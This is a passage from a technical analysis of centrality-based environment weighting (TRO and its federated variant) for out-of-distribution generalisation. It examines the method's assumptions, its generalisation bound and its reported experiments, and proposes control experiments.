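|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 6.50 |
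| Data-driven prior | 2.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 6.50 |
| Worst-loss (Group DRO) | 2.00 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 6.50 |
| Physical prior | 2.85 | 1.32 | 4.62 | 2.97 |
| Everything on 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.50 |

The data-driven prior puts 0.58 of the weight on environment 2, but uniform weights already give $\theta=2$, so $\theta$ doesn't change. The physical prior comes close to the best possible result because it uses the positions of the test environments.

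In a less evenly spaced example, the training answers are 0, 1 and 5. The two shortest distances are from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 5, so the environment at 1 is central and gets a weight of 0.58. The table gives the risk on a single unseen environment in two possible positions.

| Weights | $\theta$ | Unseen environment at 6 | Unseen environment at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-driven prior | 1.64 | 19.0 | 6.9 |
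| Uniform | 2.00 | 16.0 | 9.0 |
| Worst-loss | 2.50 | 12.25 | 12.25 |

Central weights are the worst choice if the unseen environment is at 6 and the best if it is at −1, and the training data are identical in both cases.

### Close environments and similar rules

The graph connects environments with similar inputs, but the argument requires connected environments to have similar relations between inputs and answers. In their smoothness condition, Jiang and colleagues explicitly assume that environments with similar inputs also have similar relations.

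Some of the best evidence for it comes from tests between countries. In *OT on the Map*, Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on data from one country, tested it on another, and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a model trained on the second country. They compared this drop with several distances between the two countries' data, including one based on image or caption features, one based only on coordinates, which a pretrained network called GeoCLIP turned into vectors that reflect what places look like, and plain distance on the globe. The table gives the strength of the rank correlation between each distance and the drop in accuracy, where 1 means the distance ranks all pairs of countries perfectly.

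| | Image or text features | GeoCLIP vectors | Distance on the globe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from Flickr | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Captions from Flickr | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Satellite images | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| Photographs of household objects and similar items | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Combining image features with GeoCLIP vectors raised the first figure to 0.74. All the correlations have the expected direction, but half of those for feature distance and GeoCLIP are below 0.5. Distance on the globe did worst on three of the four data sets, which is a reason to be cautious about graphs based on shared borders. *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models* (2024), which studied networks that predict activity in the visual cortex, found a similar relation of moderate strength, with a rank correlation of −0.45 between performance and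 the distance from training to test images.

These results support the premise only indirectly. Accuracy can drop because the second country has a different rule, or because its images look unfamiliar although the rule is the same. Distance can also fail to predict accuracy. *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error* (2023) tested one image classifier on many corrupted versions of the same kind of photographs. Two of these versions were almost equally far from the training data, at distances of 223.36 and 224.04, but accuracy was 61.06% on the first and 46.99% on the second. Their risks differ even though the rule is the same, because corruption leaves the correct label unchanged.

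If close environments have different rules, weighting by centrality can substantially raise the risk on an unseen environment. Suppose three hospitals have similar patients, but the middle one records length of stay in a different unit, so the answers are 1, 9 and 1. An unseen hospital resembles the outer two and has the answer 1. Uniform weights give a risk of 7.1 there, while the data-driven prior gives 21.2 because it puts most weight on the middle hospital.

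An engineer could catch this error among the training environments by adding their labels to TRO's distance, which omits them. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi included labels in their distance in earlier work that Zhang and colleagues build on.

### Unseen environments inside the training region

Tests that appear to require extrapolation often require only interpolation. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (2024) tested models on chemical and structural groups that were absent from training. Many of these test sets lay within the region of representation space that the training materials covered, and existing models generalised well to them. Only a handful of tests contained much data outside that region, and scaling did not bring the usual improvement on those tests.

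*Known Unknowns* (2025) likewise notes that predicting the properties of new materials often reduces to interpolation, and distinguishes this from predicting property values beyond the training range. The chain poses the second problem. Every weighted average of 1, 2 and 3 is at most 3, so no weights can fit environments 4 and 5.

To support their bound, Jiang and colleagues assume that the training environments and the target are independent draws from one space. This does not guarantee that the target is inside the region spanned by the training environments. If environments vary along a single line, a new draw falls outside the range of $m$ earlier ones with probability $2/(m+1)$, since each of the $m+1$ draws is equally likely to be the smallest or the largest. This probability is 50% for three training environments and 18% for ten. If environments vary independently in at least $m$ directions,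 the region spanned by $m$ of them has no volume, and a new draw almost certainly falls outside it.

If the rule changes smoothly, it may do little harm for unseen environments to be slightly outside the range of the training environments, because the nearest training environment is still a good guide. But the further outside they are, the more it matters which side they are on, and a graph of the training environments has no information about that.

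When the premise does hold, it also helps the rival method. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) restates the guarantee that Group DRO is optimal for an unknown target in the convex hull of the training distributions. In the constant-predictor example, the protection extends to positions between the training environments, even though these are not mixtures. An environment whose answers are all 2.5 is not a mixture of environments 2 and 3, but the convexity of squared loss gives

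$$(\theta-2.5)^2\le\tfrac12(\theta-2)^2+\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2,$$

so its risk is at most the larger of theirs. Centrality therefore needs a further reason to do better than worst-loss weighting inside the region, such as a lower average risk.

### Central in training and between training and test

The data-driven prior scores an environment by the paths between training environments. The argument needs paths from training environments to unseen ones, which only the physical formula counts. Qiao and Peng offer no proof that the two agree, but there is a case where they do. Take five training environments in a chain, and put one unseen environment in each of the four gaps between neighbours. Counting paths from every training environment to every unseen one gives:

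| Training environment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-driven score | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Physical score, one unseen environment in each gap | 0 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Physical score, one unseen environment beyond each end | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Physical score, two unseen environments beyond 5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

When unseen environments fill the gaps evenly, the physical scores are exactly twice the data-driven ones, so both formulas rank the environments in the same order. This supports the premise well in that case. When the unseen environments lie beyond the ends, the two formulas give different rankings, as they did on the shorter chain.

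Qiao and Peng offer the weights from DG-15, their synthetic data set, as evidence. Group DRO put the most weight on the training environment furthest from the test environments, while TRO favoured three that they describe as truly connected to the test environments. But the centrality scores stored in their code are positive for only one training environment. If they used those scores, at least two of the three favoured environments did not get their weight from being central, and could have got it from their losses instead.

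### Weight on an environment and risk on its neighbours

Suppose an engineer moves a small share $\delta$ of the weight to environment $e$ and scales the other weights down in proportion. The constant predictor then changes by $\delta(t_e-\theta)$, and to first order the risk on an unseen environment $u$ changes by

$$2\delta\,(\theta-t_u)(t_e-\theta).$$

The risk falls only if $t_e$ and $t_u$ are on the same side of $\theta$, whether or not the two environments are neighbours.

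On the chain with uniform weights, $\theta$ is already 2, so adding weight to environment 2 doesn't change any of the risks. Adding weight to environment 3 lowers the risk on 4 and 5. In the uneven example, moving a tenth of the weight to the central environment raises the risk at 6 from 16.0 to 16.8, while moving it to the environment at 5 lowers that risk to 13.7. A central environment often has little influence because the model that suits it is close to the one that training on all the environments would produce. Hospital B had no influence in the earlier three-hospital example for the same reason.

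The premise has better support when the target is known. Zhang and colleagues used China, Brazil and the United States as targets and trained classifiers on 2,000 photographs from one, two or five other countries. Choosing the countries by distance to the target consistently gave higher accuracy than choosing them at random. But adding countries didn't always help, and for the United States, accuracy fell as more were added.

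At each step, their procedure adds the country that brings the pooled data closest to the target, and the chosen countries tend to complement each other. For Brazil, it picked distant countries such as France and Portugal as well as neighbours such as Argentina. This can work better than taking the nearest countries. With the constant predictor, if the target is at 10 and the sources are at 7, 8 and 14, the nearest two give $\theta=7.5$ and a risk of 6.25, while 8 and 14 give $\theta=11$ and a risk of 1. The value of an environment depends on which others are in the mixture, and a separate centrality score for each environment cannot capture this.

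Qiao and Peng ran one direct test of centrality as fixed weights. In predicting temperatures in southern states from northern ones, these weights gave a mean squared error of 1.83, compared with 1.43 for ERM. Qiao and Peng suggest that the error was higher because the weights ignored the worst-case environments. Other possible explanations are that the third or fourth premise fails on this task, or that the softmax put nearly all the weight on a few states.

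### From the prior to the trained model

The last premise requires the prior to affect the final weights and the weights to affect the model. The second requirement holds for the constant predictor, which cannot fit all the environments at once. It can fail for a network that is able to fit every training example, unless regularisation or early stopping prevents a perfect fit.

The first part depends on TRO's penalty coefficient $\lambda$. If TRO uses the physical prior on the chain and solves its objective exactly, the solution is

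$$\theta=2+0.85\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+2}.$$

| $\lambda$ | $\theta$ | Mean test risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 6.48 |
| 1 | 2.28 | 5.16 |
| 10 | 2.71 | 3.46 |
| 100 | 2.83 | 3.03 |

At $\lambda=0.01$, the value that worked best on the flood data, TRO loses almost all the benefit of a prior that points in the right direction. The size of this effect depends on the scale of the losses, which differ much more here than in a typical classifier. An engineer who trusts the prior can choose a larger $\lambda$ or fix the weights, but then a bad prior does more harm.

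### TRO's generalisation bound

Qiao and Peng also defend TRO with a theorem about the risk on an unseen environment. They adapt it from *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019). In federated learning, many clients, such as phones, train a shared model without sharing their data. Mohri and colleagues do not know how much each client will use the model, so they minimise the worst loss over a set $\Lambda$ of possible client weights.

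Let $B$ be the largest possible loss, $n$ the total number of training examples and $P_q$ the mixture with weights $q$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, their bound for a test distribution $P$ is

$$R_P(f)\le\max_{q\in\Lambda}\sum_e q_e\hat R_e(f)+2\mathfrak R(\Lambda)+B\min_{q\in\Lambda}\|P-P_q\|_1+B\epsilon+B\sqrt{\frac{s(\Lambda)}{2n}\log\frac{|\Lambda_\epsilon|}{\delta}}.$$

The first term is the worst weighted training loss. The second, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the class of models can fit random noise. The third is the distance from the test distribution to the nearest allowed mixture. The last two account for the error from finite samples. $\Lambda_\epsilon$ is a finite set of weight vectors that comes within $\epsilon$ of every vector in $\Lambda$. The skewness $s(\Lambda)$ is the largest value of $n\sum_e q_e^2/n_e$. It is 1 when the weights equal ERM's sample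 shares and larger for any other weights.

In the same notation, with $m$ training environments, Qiao and Peng state

$$R_P(f)\le\hat R_\Lambda(f,q)+2\mathfrak R(\Lambda)+B\,D(P\,\|\,P_\Lambda)+B\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\log\frac{|\Lambda|}{\delta}}.$$

The following table compares the terms and gives the effect of narrowing $\Lambda$ in the original bound, for a fixed model.

| | Mohri and colleagues | Qiao and Peng | Effect of a narrower $\Lambda$ |
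|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Worst over $\Lambda$ | At weights $q$, which the theorem does not specify | Falls or stays the same |
| Complexity | Worst over $\Lambda$ | The same | Falls or stays the same |
| Distance to the test distribution | Summed absolute difference from the nearest mixture | Unspecified distance, with no minimum over mixtures | Rises or stays the same |
| Sampling error | Number of examples, skewness and a finite cover | Number of environments and the size of $\Lambda$ | Falls or stays the same |

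The changes to the last term matter most. In Mohri and colleagues' notation, $m$ is the number of examples, while in Qiao and Peng's it is the number of environments, which may explain why the denominator changed. Using the number of environments makes the term larger than necessary, but this is harmless if every environment has at least $m$ examples, because the increase then more than makes up for the missing skewness. The size of $\Lambda$ is a more serious problem. $\Lambda$ contains all the weights within some distance of a prior, so it is infinite, which makes the logarithm infinite and the bound uninformative. The original avoids this by using the finite set $\Lambda_\epsilon$, which adds the term $B\epsilon$ to the bound. TRO's theorem still begins "for any $\epsilon$", but $\epsilon$ does not appear in its formula.

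The distance term is the only one that involves the unseen environment, and the prior cannot reduce it. If $\Delta$ is the full simplex of weights and $\Lambda$ is part of it, then

$$\min_{q\in\Lambda}\|P-P_q\|_1\;\ge\;\min_{q\in\Delta}\|P-P_q\|_1,$$

because the nearest mixture in a smaller set cannot be nearer than the nearest in a larger set that contains it. Qiao and Peng write that the prior can bound the risk tightly by minimising this distance, as long as the test distribution is in the convex hull. But in that case the distance is already zero for Group DRO, which allows every mixture. Suppose the test distribution is an equal mixture of environments 1 and 3. If $\Lambda$ contains only the data-driven prior, the distance rises from zero to 1.15.

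Narrowing the set $\Lambda$ can still lower the whole bound by reducing the worst training loss as well as the complexity and sampling terms. This is a gain if the smaller set still contains a mixture close to the test distribution, but lowering the bound does not necessarily lower the risk. On the chain at $\theta=2$, the training losses are 1, 0 and 1. The training-loss term is 1 for Group DRO and 0.42 if $\Lambda$ contains only the data-driven prior, but both methods produce the same model with the same test risk.

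In many practical cases, the bound is uninformative for every $\Lambda$. If two distributions do not overlap, their summed absolute difference is 2, however similar their examples look. For an error rate, where $B=1$, the bound is then above 2, although no error rate exceeds 1. A distance such as the Wasserstein distance would reflect this similarity, but using it in the bound would require also assuming that the loss changes smoothly with the inputs.

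Neither the bound nor its proof uses centrality. Mohri and colleagues' proof, which involves no graph, replaces one training example at a time, measures how much this can change the gap between true and training loss, and then covers $\Lambda$ with finitely many weight vectors. Qiao and Peng's appendix proves their two convergence theorems but not this bound, which contains no centrality scores. The same theorem would therefore hold for a set of weights around the least central environment.

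Mohri and colleagues recommend keeping the weights close to a prior, but their prior is the vector of sample shares, $n_e/n$. Their training objective subtracts a penalty proportional to $\sum_e(q_e-n_e/n)^2/(n_e/n)$. This sum equals the skewness minus 1. With three environments of equal size, the data-driven prior has a skewness of 1.27, compared with 1 for uniform weights, so it is slightly worse by this criterion.

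*Distributionally Robust Graph Out-of-Distribution Recommendation via Diffusion Model* (2025) reuses TRO's assumption in a method for recommending products and videos. It builds its reference distribution from the 10% of nodes with the highest betweenness in a graph of users and items. Its proof starts with a standard bound on the training distribution and adds the distance to the test distribution in the last step, without a derivation. Centrality does not appear in this proof either. The proof also assumes that the ranking loss never exceeds $\log 2$, which is true only when the model already ranks the item a user prefers above the other one.

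### When centrality is a reasonable bet

For the constant predictor, uniform weights give the mean of the training answers, worst-loss weights give the midpoint of the extremes, and the data-driven prior moves $\theta$ from the mean towards the median. Which is best depends on how environments are distributed. Suppose three training environments and one unseen environment are independent draws from the same symmetric distribution with variance 1. In an unbounded distribution with heavy tails, such as the Laplace distribution, environments far from the rest are more common than in a normal distribution. The expected test risks are:

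| Distribution of environments | Uniform weights | Data-driven prior | Worst-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread over a fixed range | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| Normal | 1.33 | 1.35 | 1.36 |
| Laplace | 1.33 | 1.30 | 1.43 |

The data-driven prior is best only for the heavy-tailed distribution, where it beats uniform weights by about 2%. It beats worst-loss weighting by more, about 9%, because that method depends entirely on the two extreme environments.

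The gain can be much larger if an extreme environment is misleading. In the uneven example, suppose the environment at 5 has a faulty sensor and the unseen environments are at 0 and 2, on either side of the central one. The mean test risk is 1.40 with the data-driven prior, 2.00 with uniform weights and 3.25 with worst-loss weights. If the extreme environments are unreliable only because they have few examples, a graph is unnecessary, because ERM weights environments by sample share and so already gives them little weight. Centrality can help when an environment has plenty of data but the data are wrong or unusual.

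Giving central environments more weight is therefore reasonable when three conditions hold: the unseen environments are likely to lie on all sides of the central ones, the extremes are noisy or atypical, and the prediction rule changes smoothly from one environment to the next. A hospital network that expands into towns between its existing sites may meet these conditions if similar towns have similar patients and treatments. A model trained on past years and used in future ones does not meet the first, because all the unseen years come after the training years. The latest training years are then better candidates for extra weight than the central ones.

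## Experiments on centrality-based weighting

TRO had the best average score on unseen environments in six of Qiao and Peng's eight tests. They compared two centrality priors with each other but not with a uniform or random prior, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from centrality.

### Synthetic environments

Qiao and Peng trained on six connected environments of DG-15 and tested on the other nine, with 100 examples in each. On DG-60 they trained on six environments and tested on 54. The table gives percentage accuracy on the test environments.

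| | ERM | REx | Group DRO | TRO, physical prior | TRO, data-driven prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DG-15 | 58.0 | 57.2 | 43.2 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| DG-60 | 76.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 | 89.2 | 90.7 |

On DG-15, Group DRO did worse than random guessing, which would average 50%. Qiao and Peng's chart of TRO's final weights is labelled with an accuracy of 67.56%, which is the score of the physical version. The three environments that TRO favoured in the chart therefore probably got their weight from a prior that uses the positions of the test environments. This would also explain why the chart doesn't match the data-driven scores stored in the code.

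The settings in Qiao and Peng's code show how much the prior matters in each test. The penalty coefficient $\lambda$ is 100 for DG-15 and 0.001 for DG-60, the two ends of the range they searched. The code sets no examples aside for validation, so it doesn't show how they chose these values.

On DG-15, the prior largely determines the weights. The code divides the centrality scores by their sum instead of applying the softmax described in the paper, so the one environment with a positive score gets the whole prior. With $\lambda=100$ and a step size of 1, the penalty pulls the weights back to the prior so strongly that TRO trains on that environment alone for about half the steps or more. A uniform prior would not work as a control at these settings, because each update would overshoot and multiply any departure from equal weights by about 99, swinging the weights to the edges of the simplex.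 ERM gives the six environments equal weight here, so TRO's ten-point gain over it probably comes from training mostly on the chosen environment.

But this was only one choice among six environments. Qiao and Peng describe three of the six as connected to the test environments, so a random pick would be one of those three half the time. Training also lasted only 200 steps at a low learning rate, so part of the gap may reflect how fast each method learns. According to a comment in the code, users should replace the stored scores with newly computed ones, so the published run may have used different scores.

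The prior has almost no effect on DG-60. With $\lambda=0.001$, the penalty never has more effect than a 0.002 difference in loss, and the code starts from equal weights rather than from the prior. If these settings produced the published scores, centrality cannot explain TRO's 11-point lead over Group DRO. The penalty is also too weak to have damped the weights, so the remaining difference between the methods is the update rule.

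Qiao and Peng state that all their results cover three random seeds, but the DG-15 scores look like they come from single runs. Six of the seven published scores, which include two further methods, correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 900. An average over three runs would correspond to a whole number only about one time in three. The scores of the two versions of TRO differ by three test examples.

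### Temperatures across the United States

The weather task is to predict a state's average temperature in the next six months from the previous six, using data from 2008 to 2019. Qiao and Peng trained on the 24 eastern states and tested on the 24 western ones, then did the same from north to south. The table gives mean squared errors, with the north-to-south results grouped by distance from the nearest training state. The fixed-weights column shows a baseline that gives each state a constant weight based on its centrality.

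| | ERM | REx | Group DRO | Fixed centrality weights | TRO, physical | TRO, data-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East to west, all states | 1.716 | 1.616 | 1.684 | | 1.466 | 1.458 |
| North to south, one border away | 1.084 | 0.487 | 0.931 | 1.320 | 0.889 | 0.855 |
| North to south, two borders away | 1.265 | 0.944 | 1.170 | 1.604 | 0.991 | 0.950 |
| North to south, farther | 1.975 | 2.266 | 2.027 | 2.635 | 1.678 | 1.604 |
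| North to south, all states | 1.426 | 1.194 | 1.356 | 1.829 | 1.177 | 1.129 |

With the data-driven prior, TRO's error was 15% lower than ERM's from east to west and 21% lower from north to south. These are large improvements, but Qiao and Peng do not report how much results varied between runs for this task.

From north to south, the best method depends on distance from the training region. REx's error was just over half of TRO's in the states bordering that region, matched it two borders away, and was much higher farther out. The averages imply that these three groups contain 10, 6 and 8 states. Across the nearest 16 states, the mean error was 0.66 for REx and 0.89 for TRO, so TRO's overall lead of 5% comes entirely from the eight most distant states.

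The two priors gave similar results, even though only the physical prior uses the positions of the test states, information that made a large difference in the earlier chain example. The data-driven prior did slightly better on both weather tasks and both synthetic data sets, and Qiao and Peng conclude that its graph captures the relations between environments more accurately. But the results could also be similar because the content of the prior has little effect.

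### Two readings of the fixed-weight test

Fixed centrality weights test centrality most directly because nothing else affects the weights. They raised the north-to-south error by 28% compared with ERM. The error rose at every distance, by 22% next to the training region and 33% in the farthest states.

One possible reason is the shape of the map. Qiao and Peng found that Pennsylvania was the most influential state under the physical prior, and that New York, Pennsylvania and Massachusetts were the most influential under the data-driven prior. New England connects to the rest of the country only through New York, and paths from there to the South continue through Pennsylvania or New Jersey. Pennsylvania's high score therefore partly reflects the layout of the north-eastern states, which has little to do with temperatures in Texas.

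Qiao and Peng argue that TRO's strength comes from combining the worst-case environments with the influential ones. Every state supplies the same months of data, so ERM gives them equal weight, and the four results fit into a small table:

| | Fixed weights | Weights that respond to losses |
|---|---|---|
| Without centrality | 1.426 (ERM) | 1.356 (Group DRO) |
| With centrality | 1.829 | 1.129 (TRO) |

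On this reading, centrality is harmful alone but useful once the weights can also respond to losses. A central state that is already easy to predict would then lose weight to harder ones, while the prior would keep outliers from getting too much weight.

However, besides the prior, TRO adds a penalty that limits how far the weights can move, and it changes Group DRO's update rule. Group DRO can put nearly all its weight on one or two unusual states, and a pull towards almost any moderate set of weights might prevent that. The penalty could therefore produce the gain even with a uniform prior.

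TRO might do as well or better with a uniform prior than with the centrality prior, but nobody has reported the run. With a uniform prior, a very large $\lambda$ gives ERM, provided the weight updates don't overshoot, and a very small one gives roughly Group DRO, so the errors at the two ends are 1.426 and 1.356. An intermediate $\lambda$ could do better than both, as it did with the centrality prior, where the errors at the two ends are 1.829 and 1.356 and TRO reached 1.129 in between. The uniform prior also has a much better fixed-weight result, 1.426 compared with 1.829. Qiao and Peng don't report which $\lambda$ they used for this task, so it isn't clear how strongly the centrality prior affected the weights.

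A shuffled prior would be an even better control. It keeps the same set of prior weights but assigns them to environments at random, so Pennsylvania's weight might go to Montana. A uniform prior differs from the centrality prior in both which environments it favours and how concentrated it is, while a shuffled prior differs only in which environments it favours. Qiao and Peng tested neither, and the released code doesn't include the weather experiment, so others would have to rebuild it to try these controls.

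### Image benchmarks and an accidental control

Qiao and Peng also tested TRO on three of DomainBed's seven data sets, leaving out each of the four environments in turn. They took the scores for the other methods from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the reported uncertainty in brackets.

| | ERM | Group DRO | TRO | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
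| PACS | 85.7 (0.5) | 84.1 (0.4) | 86.5 (0.4) | 86.0 (0.2) |
| TerraIncognita | 47.2 (0.4) | 47.0 (0.3) | 49.0 (0.6) | 49.3 (1.4) |
| VLCS | 77.4 (0.3) | 77.2 (0.6) | 77.2 (0.5) | 78.7 (0.3) |

Averaged over the three data sets, TRO scored 0.8 points higher than ERM and 1.5 points higher than Group DRO. On PACS, the gain over ERM came entirely from the run with cartoons held out, where TRO scored 82.1% and ERM 77.9%. On the other three environments, ERM was slightly better on average. The gain on TerraIncognita was clearer, at 1.8 points, and TRO beat ERM at three of the four camera locations.

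Each of these graphs has only three nodes. In the PACS run with cartoons held out, art was the central environment, but a random choice would have picked it one time in three.

VLCS may provide an accidental control. Qiao and Peng suggest that TRO only tied with Group DRO on VLCS because its four photograph collections are so similar that all the training environments have the same centrality. If so, the prior was uniform and the penalty alone brought no gain, which would support their view that centrality matters.

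The first of two problems with this argument is that Qiao and Peng inferred the equal centralities from the tie and report no measurements of them. In the released code, the cut-off for drawing an edge is a percentile of the distances, so shrinking all the distances by the same factor leaves the graph unchanged. With three unequal distances, the centralities are equal only if the cut-off keeps at most one edge, which depends on the chosen percentile and not on how similar the collections are. If they used the same percentile that produces a chain on PACS, one VLCS environment was central and weighting by centrality did not help.

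The second problem is that the penalty explanation also predicts a near tie on VLCS. ERM and Group DRO differed by only 0.2 points there, so weights between theirs could bring little improvement. On PACS, where Group DRO was 1.6 points behind ERM, moderating its weights could recover more. TerraIncognita fits this explanation less well, since ERM and Group DRO were again 0.2 points apart but TRO was about two points above both. Despite the tie on VLCS, TRO was 2.5 points better than Group DRO with the LabelMe collection held out and 2.9 points worse with VOC2007 held out.

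### One unseen flood

In the flood test, Qiao and Peng trained on ten floods and held out Bolivia. TRO reached an IoU of 0.450 on Bolivia, compared with 0.433 for Group DRO and 0.430 for ERM. On new images from the ten training floods, ERM scored slightly higher, at 0.489 to TRO's 0.485.

A lead of 0.017 to 0.020 on a single flood is weak evidence. Bolivia has only 15 hand-labelled tiles, and Qiao and Peng don't report how much results vary between runs. Testing every method on the same tiles removes some of the noise but can't show whether the ranking would hold for another flood. Leaving out each of the 11 floods in turn would give 11 comparisons instead of one.

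The prior is also unlikely to explain the lead over Group DRO if $\lambda$ was 0.01, the value Qiao and Peng report as best, because small differences in loss then outweigh the prior. Their chart of results for different values of $\lambda$ uses validation images from the ten training floods, so it doesn't show how $\lambda$ affects results on Bolivia.

The floods in India and Nigeria were the most central, and those in Ghana and Cambodia were the least. Qiao and Peng suggest that heavy rain caused the first two, as it does most floods, while the other two had unusual causes such as a dam collapse. They take this as a sign that the graph matches domain knowledge, but they found the explanation after seeing the ranking. The ten floods differ in cause, terrain, climate and season, so many pairs would have something in common. A stronger test would be to predict the central floods from their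 causes before computing the graph, or to check whether removing India or Nigeria harms the Bolivian map more than removing Ghana does.

### The federated version

*Beyond the Federation* (Ma, Li and Peng, 2024) introduces topology-aware federated learning (TFL), a later method from the same laboratory that uses the same idea when hospitals or other clients cannot share their data. TFL trains a model at each client and joins two clients by an edge if their models' parameters are similar enough. It then computes betweenness, applies a softmax and uses the result as the prior in TRO's objective.

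The table compares how centrality-based weighting, FedAvg (the standard way of averaging client models) and DRFA (a federated form of worst-loss weighting) perform on unseen clients. The last column shows results for ordinary training on pooled data. Higher values are better in the first three rows, and lower values are better in the last two.

| | FedAvg | DRFA | TFL | Pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
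| PACS, accuracy (%) | 67.4 | 68.4 | 70.0 | |
| Intensive-care deaths, AUC (%) | 57.2 | 57.2 | 58.4 | 67.0 |
| Brain tumours, Dice overlap (%) | 71.5 | 72.1 | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Temperature, east to west, squared error | 0.626 | 0.545 | 0.498 | 0.400 |
| Temperature, north to south, squared error | 2.017 | 1.897 | 1.743 | 1.449 |

TFL beat worst-loss weighting in all five tests, which makes it less likely that TRO's gains were due to chance. The intensive-care test is useful because it has 58 training hospitals and 14 unseen ones, far more than the image benchmarks. But the gain there was 1.2 points, compared with almost ten from pooling the data. Ma and colleagues report the best AUC and the communication round that produced it, so all methods' scores may be somewhat inflated.

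Like TRO's experiments, the main experiments here don't include a uniform prior with some freedom to deviate from it. Ma and colleagues do point out that a uniform prior with no such freedom gives FedAvg. They also vary the graph, using five cut-offs for drawing edges. With art held out of PACS, these gave accuracies from 57.7% to 59.1%, all above DRFA's 56.6%. The main result for art is the score at the best cut-off.

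Here too, the explanations of which clients are central came after the results. Most of the influential hospitals were in the Midwest and South and none were in the Northeast, which Ma and colleagues consider reasonable because the test hospitals were in the West. In Qiao and Peng's north-to-south task, by contrast, the most central states were all in the Northeast. Errors are not comparable between the two papers either. Pooled training had an error of 0.400 in Ma and colleagues' paper and 1.716 in the TRO paper, on what both describe as the same east-to-west task.

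### Ensembles and an outside comparison

Qiao and colleagues report that structure-informed risk minimisation (SRM), which weights the models in an ensemble, performs better under distribution shift than existing ways of combining models. Cetinkaya and colleagues independently compared their own implementation of SRM with other methods on four text tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Test | ERM | Group DRO | SRM |
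|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5, film reviews | Only the hardest class | 28.3 | 32.5 | 29.3 |
| TREC, types of question | Only the hardest class | 67.1 | 69.9 | 67.7 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Worst demographic group | 56.8 | 57.7 | 55.1 |
| HuffPost, news headlines | Worst later year | 76.8 | 75.6 | 77.0 |

SRM scored below Group DRO on three tasks and above it on one. The first two tests favour Group DRO by design, since their test sets consist of the hardest class, which is the case worst-loss weighting is meant for. SRM scored between ERM and Group DRO on both, as expected of a method that restrains the weights. On TREC, it still scored between them on average when Cetinkaya and colleagues removed models from the ensemble or added weak, badly calibrated or highly correlated ones.

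HuffPost is closer to the problem of unseen environments, because the ensemble learned its weights on headlines from 2012 to 2015 and the test headlines were from 2016 to 2018. In the worst year, SRM beat Group DRO by 1.4 points but beat ERM by only 0.2, so most of its advantage over Group DRO came from avoiding the harm caused by worst-loss weighting.

On CivilComments, by contrast, the prior was uniform and SRM did worse than both ERM and Group DRO, so a penalty with a uniform prior does not always improve on them. But the nodes in this implementation are classes rather than sources of data, so none of the four results directly tests the centrality of environments. They are also not a replication of TRO, which trains a whole network rather than a few ensemble weights.

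### An experiment that would settle the question

The easiest test needs only the released code for DG-15. The stored prior puts all its weight on one of six environments, and moving that weight to each of the other five takes a one-line change and 200 training steps. If the central environment gave the best result, that would support centrality, but there is a one in six chance of this happening even if centrality doesn't matter. With three environments, as in PACS, the chance is one in three, so a convincing test needs many more environments.

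Either the weather data, with 24 training states, or the intensive-care data, with 58 training hospitals, would be large enough. Researchers would compute centrality from the training data alone and record it before looking at the test environments. They would then move a small share of the weight to one training environment at a time, retrain, and measure the average risk on the test environments. With 24 states and five seeds, this would take 125 runs, including five with equal weights.

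Let $b_e$ be the fall in average unseen risk per unit of weight moved to environment $e$, starting from equal weights. If the engineer moves a small share $s$ of the weight from equal weights towards the prior $p$, the unseen risk changes by approximately

$$\Delta R\approx-s\sum_{e=1}^{m}\left(p_e-\frac1m\right)b_e=-s\,m\,\mathrm{Cov}(p,b).$$

For small moves, the prior therefore helps only if it covaries positively with the measured benefit. The fixed-weight test on the north-to-south task, which corresponds to $s=1$, raised the error by 0.403. This suggests a negative covariance, but the approximation may fail over such a large move, so repeating the test with $s=0.1$ would be more informative.

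With few environments, only a strong correlation is statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, the correlation must be at least about 0.81 with six environments, 0.40 with 24 and 0.26 with 58. Researchers should also check whether centrality still predicts the benefit after accounting for each environment's size and loss, since a graph adds nothing if size and loss already explain the benefit.

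A second set of runs would test the full method by comparing TRO under a centrality prior, a uniform prior and many shuffled priors. All runs would use the same starting weights, range of $\lambda$ and update rule, with steps small enough not to overshoot. Researchers would choose $\lambda$ on separate validation environments. The centrality prior should beat nearly all the shuffled ones if centrality carries useful information. If the improvement comes from the penalty instead, the uniform prior should do about as well as the centrality prior.

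Both sets of runs should split the data in several ways. Holding out states at random places many of them between training states, where the argument for centrality is strongest, while holding out the South tests extrapolation. A benefit only in the first case would show that engineers can use centrality for interpolation but not extrapolation. The individual runs would also measure each environment's influence, which researchers could try as a prior on a new set of unseen environments.

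## Weighting data sources in language-model training

Developers train language models on text from many sources, such as web pages, books, code and scientific papers. The proportions of these sources affect how well a model does on later tasks, and nobody can list all of those tasks in advance. Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023), in *DoGE*, give the example of RedPajama, a public corpus that takes 72.6% of its text from the web crawl CommonCrawl and 1.7% from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

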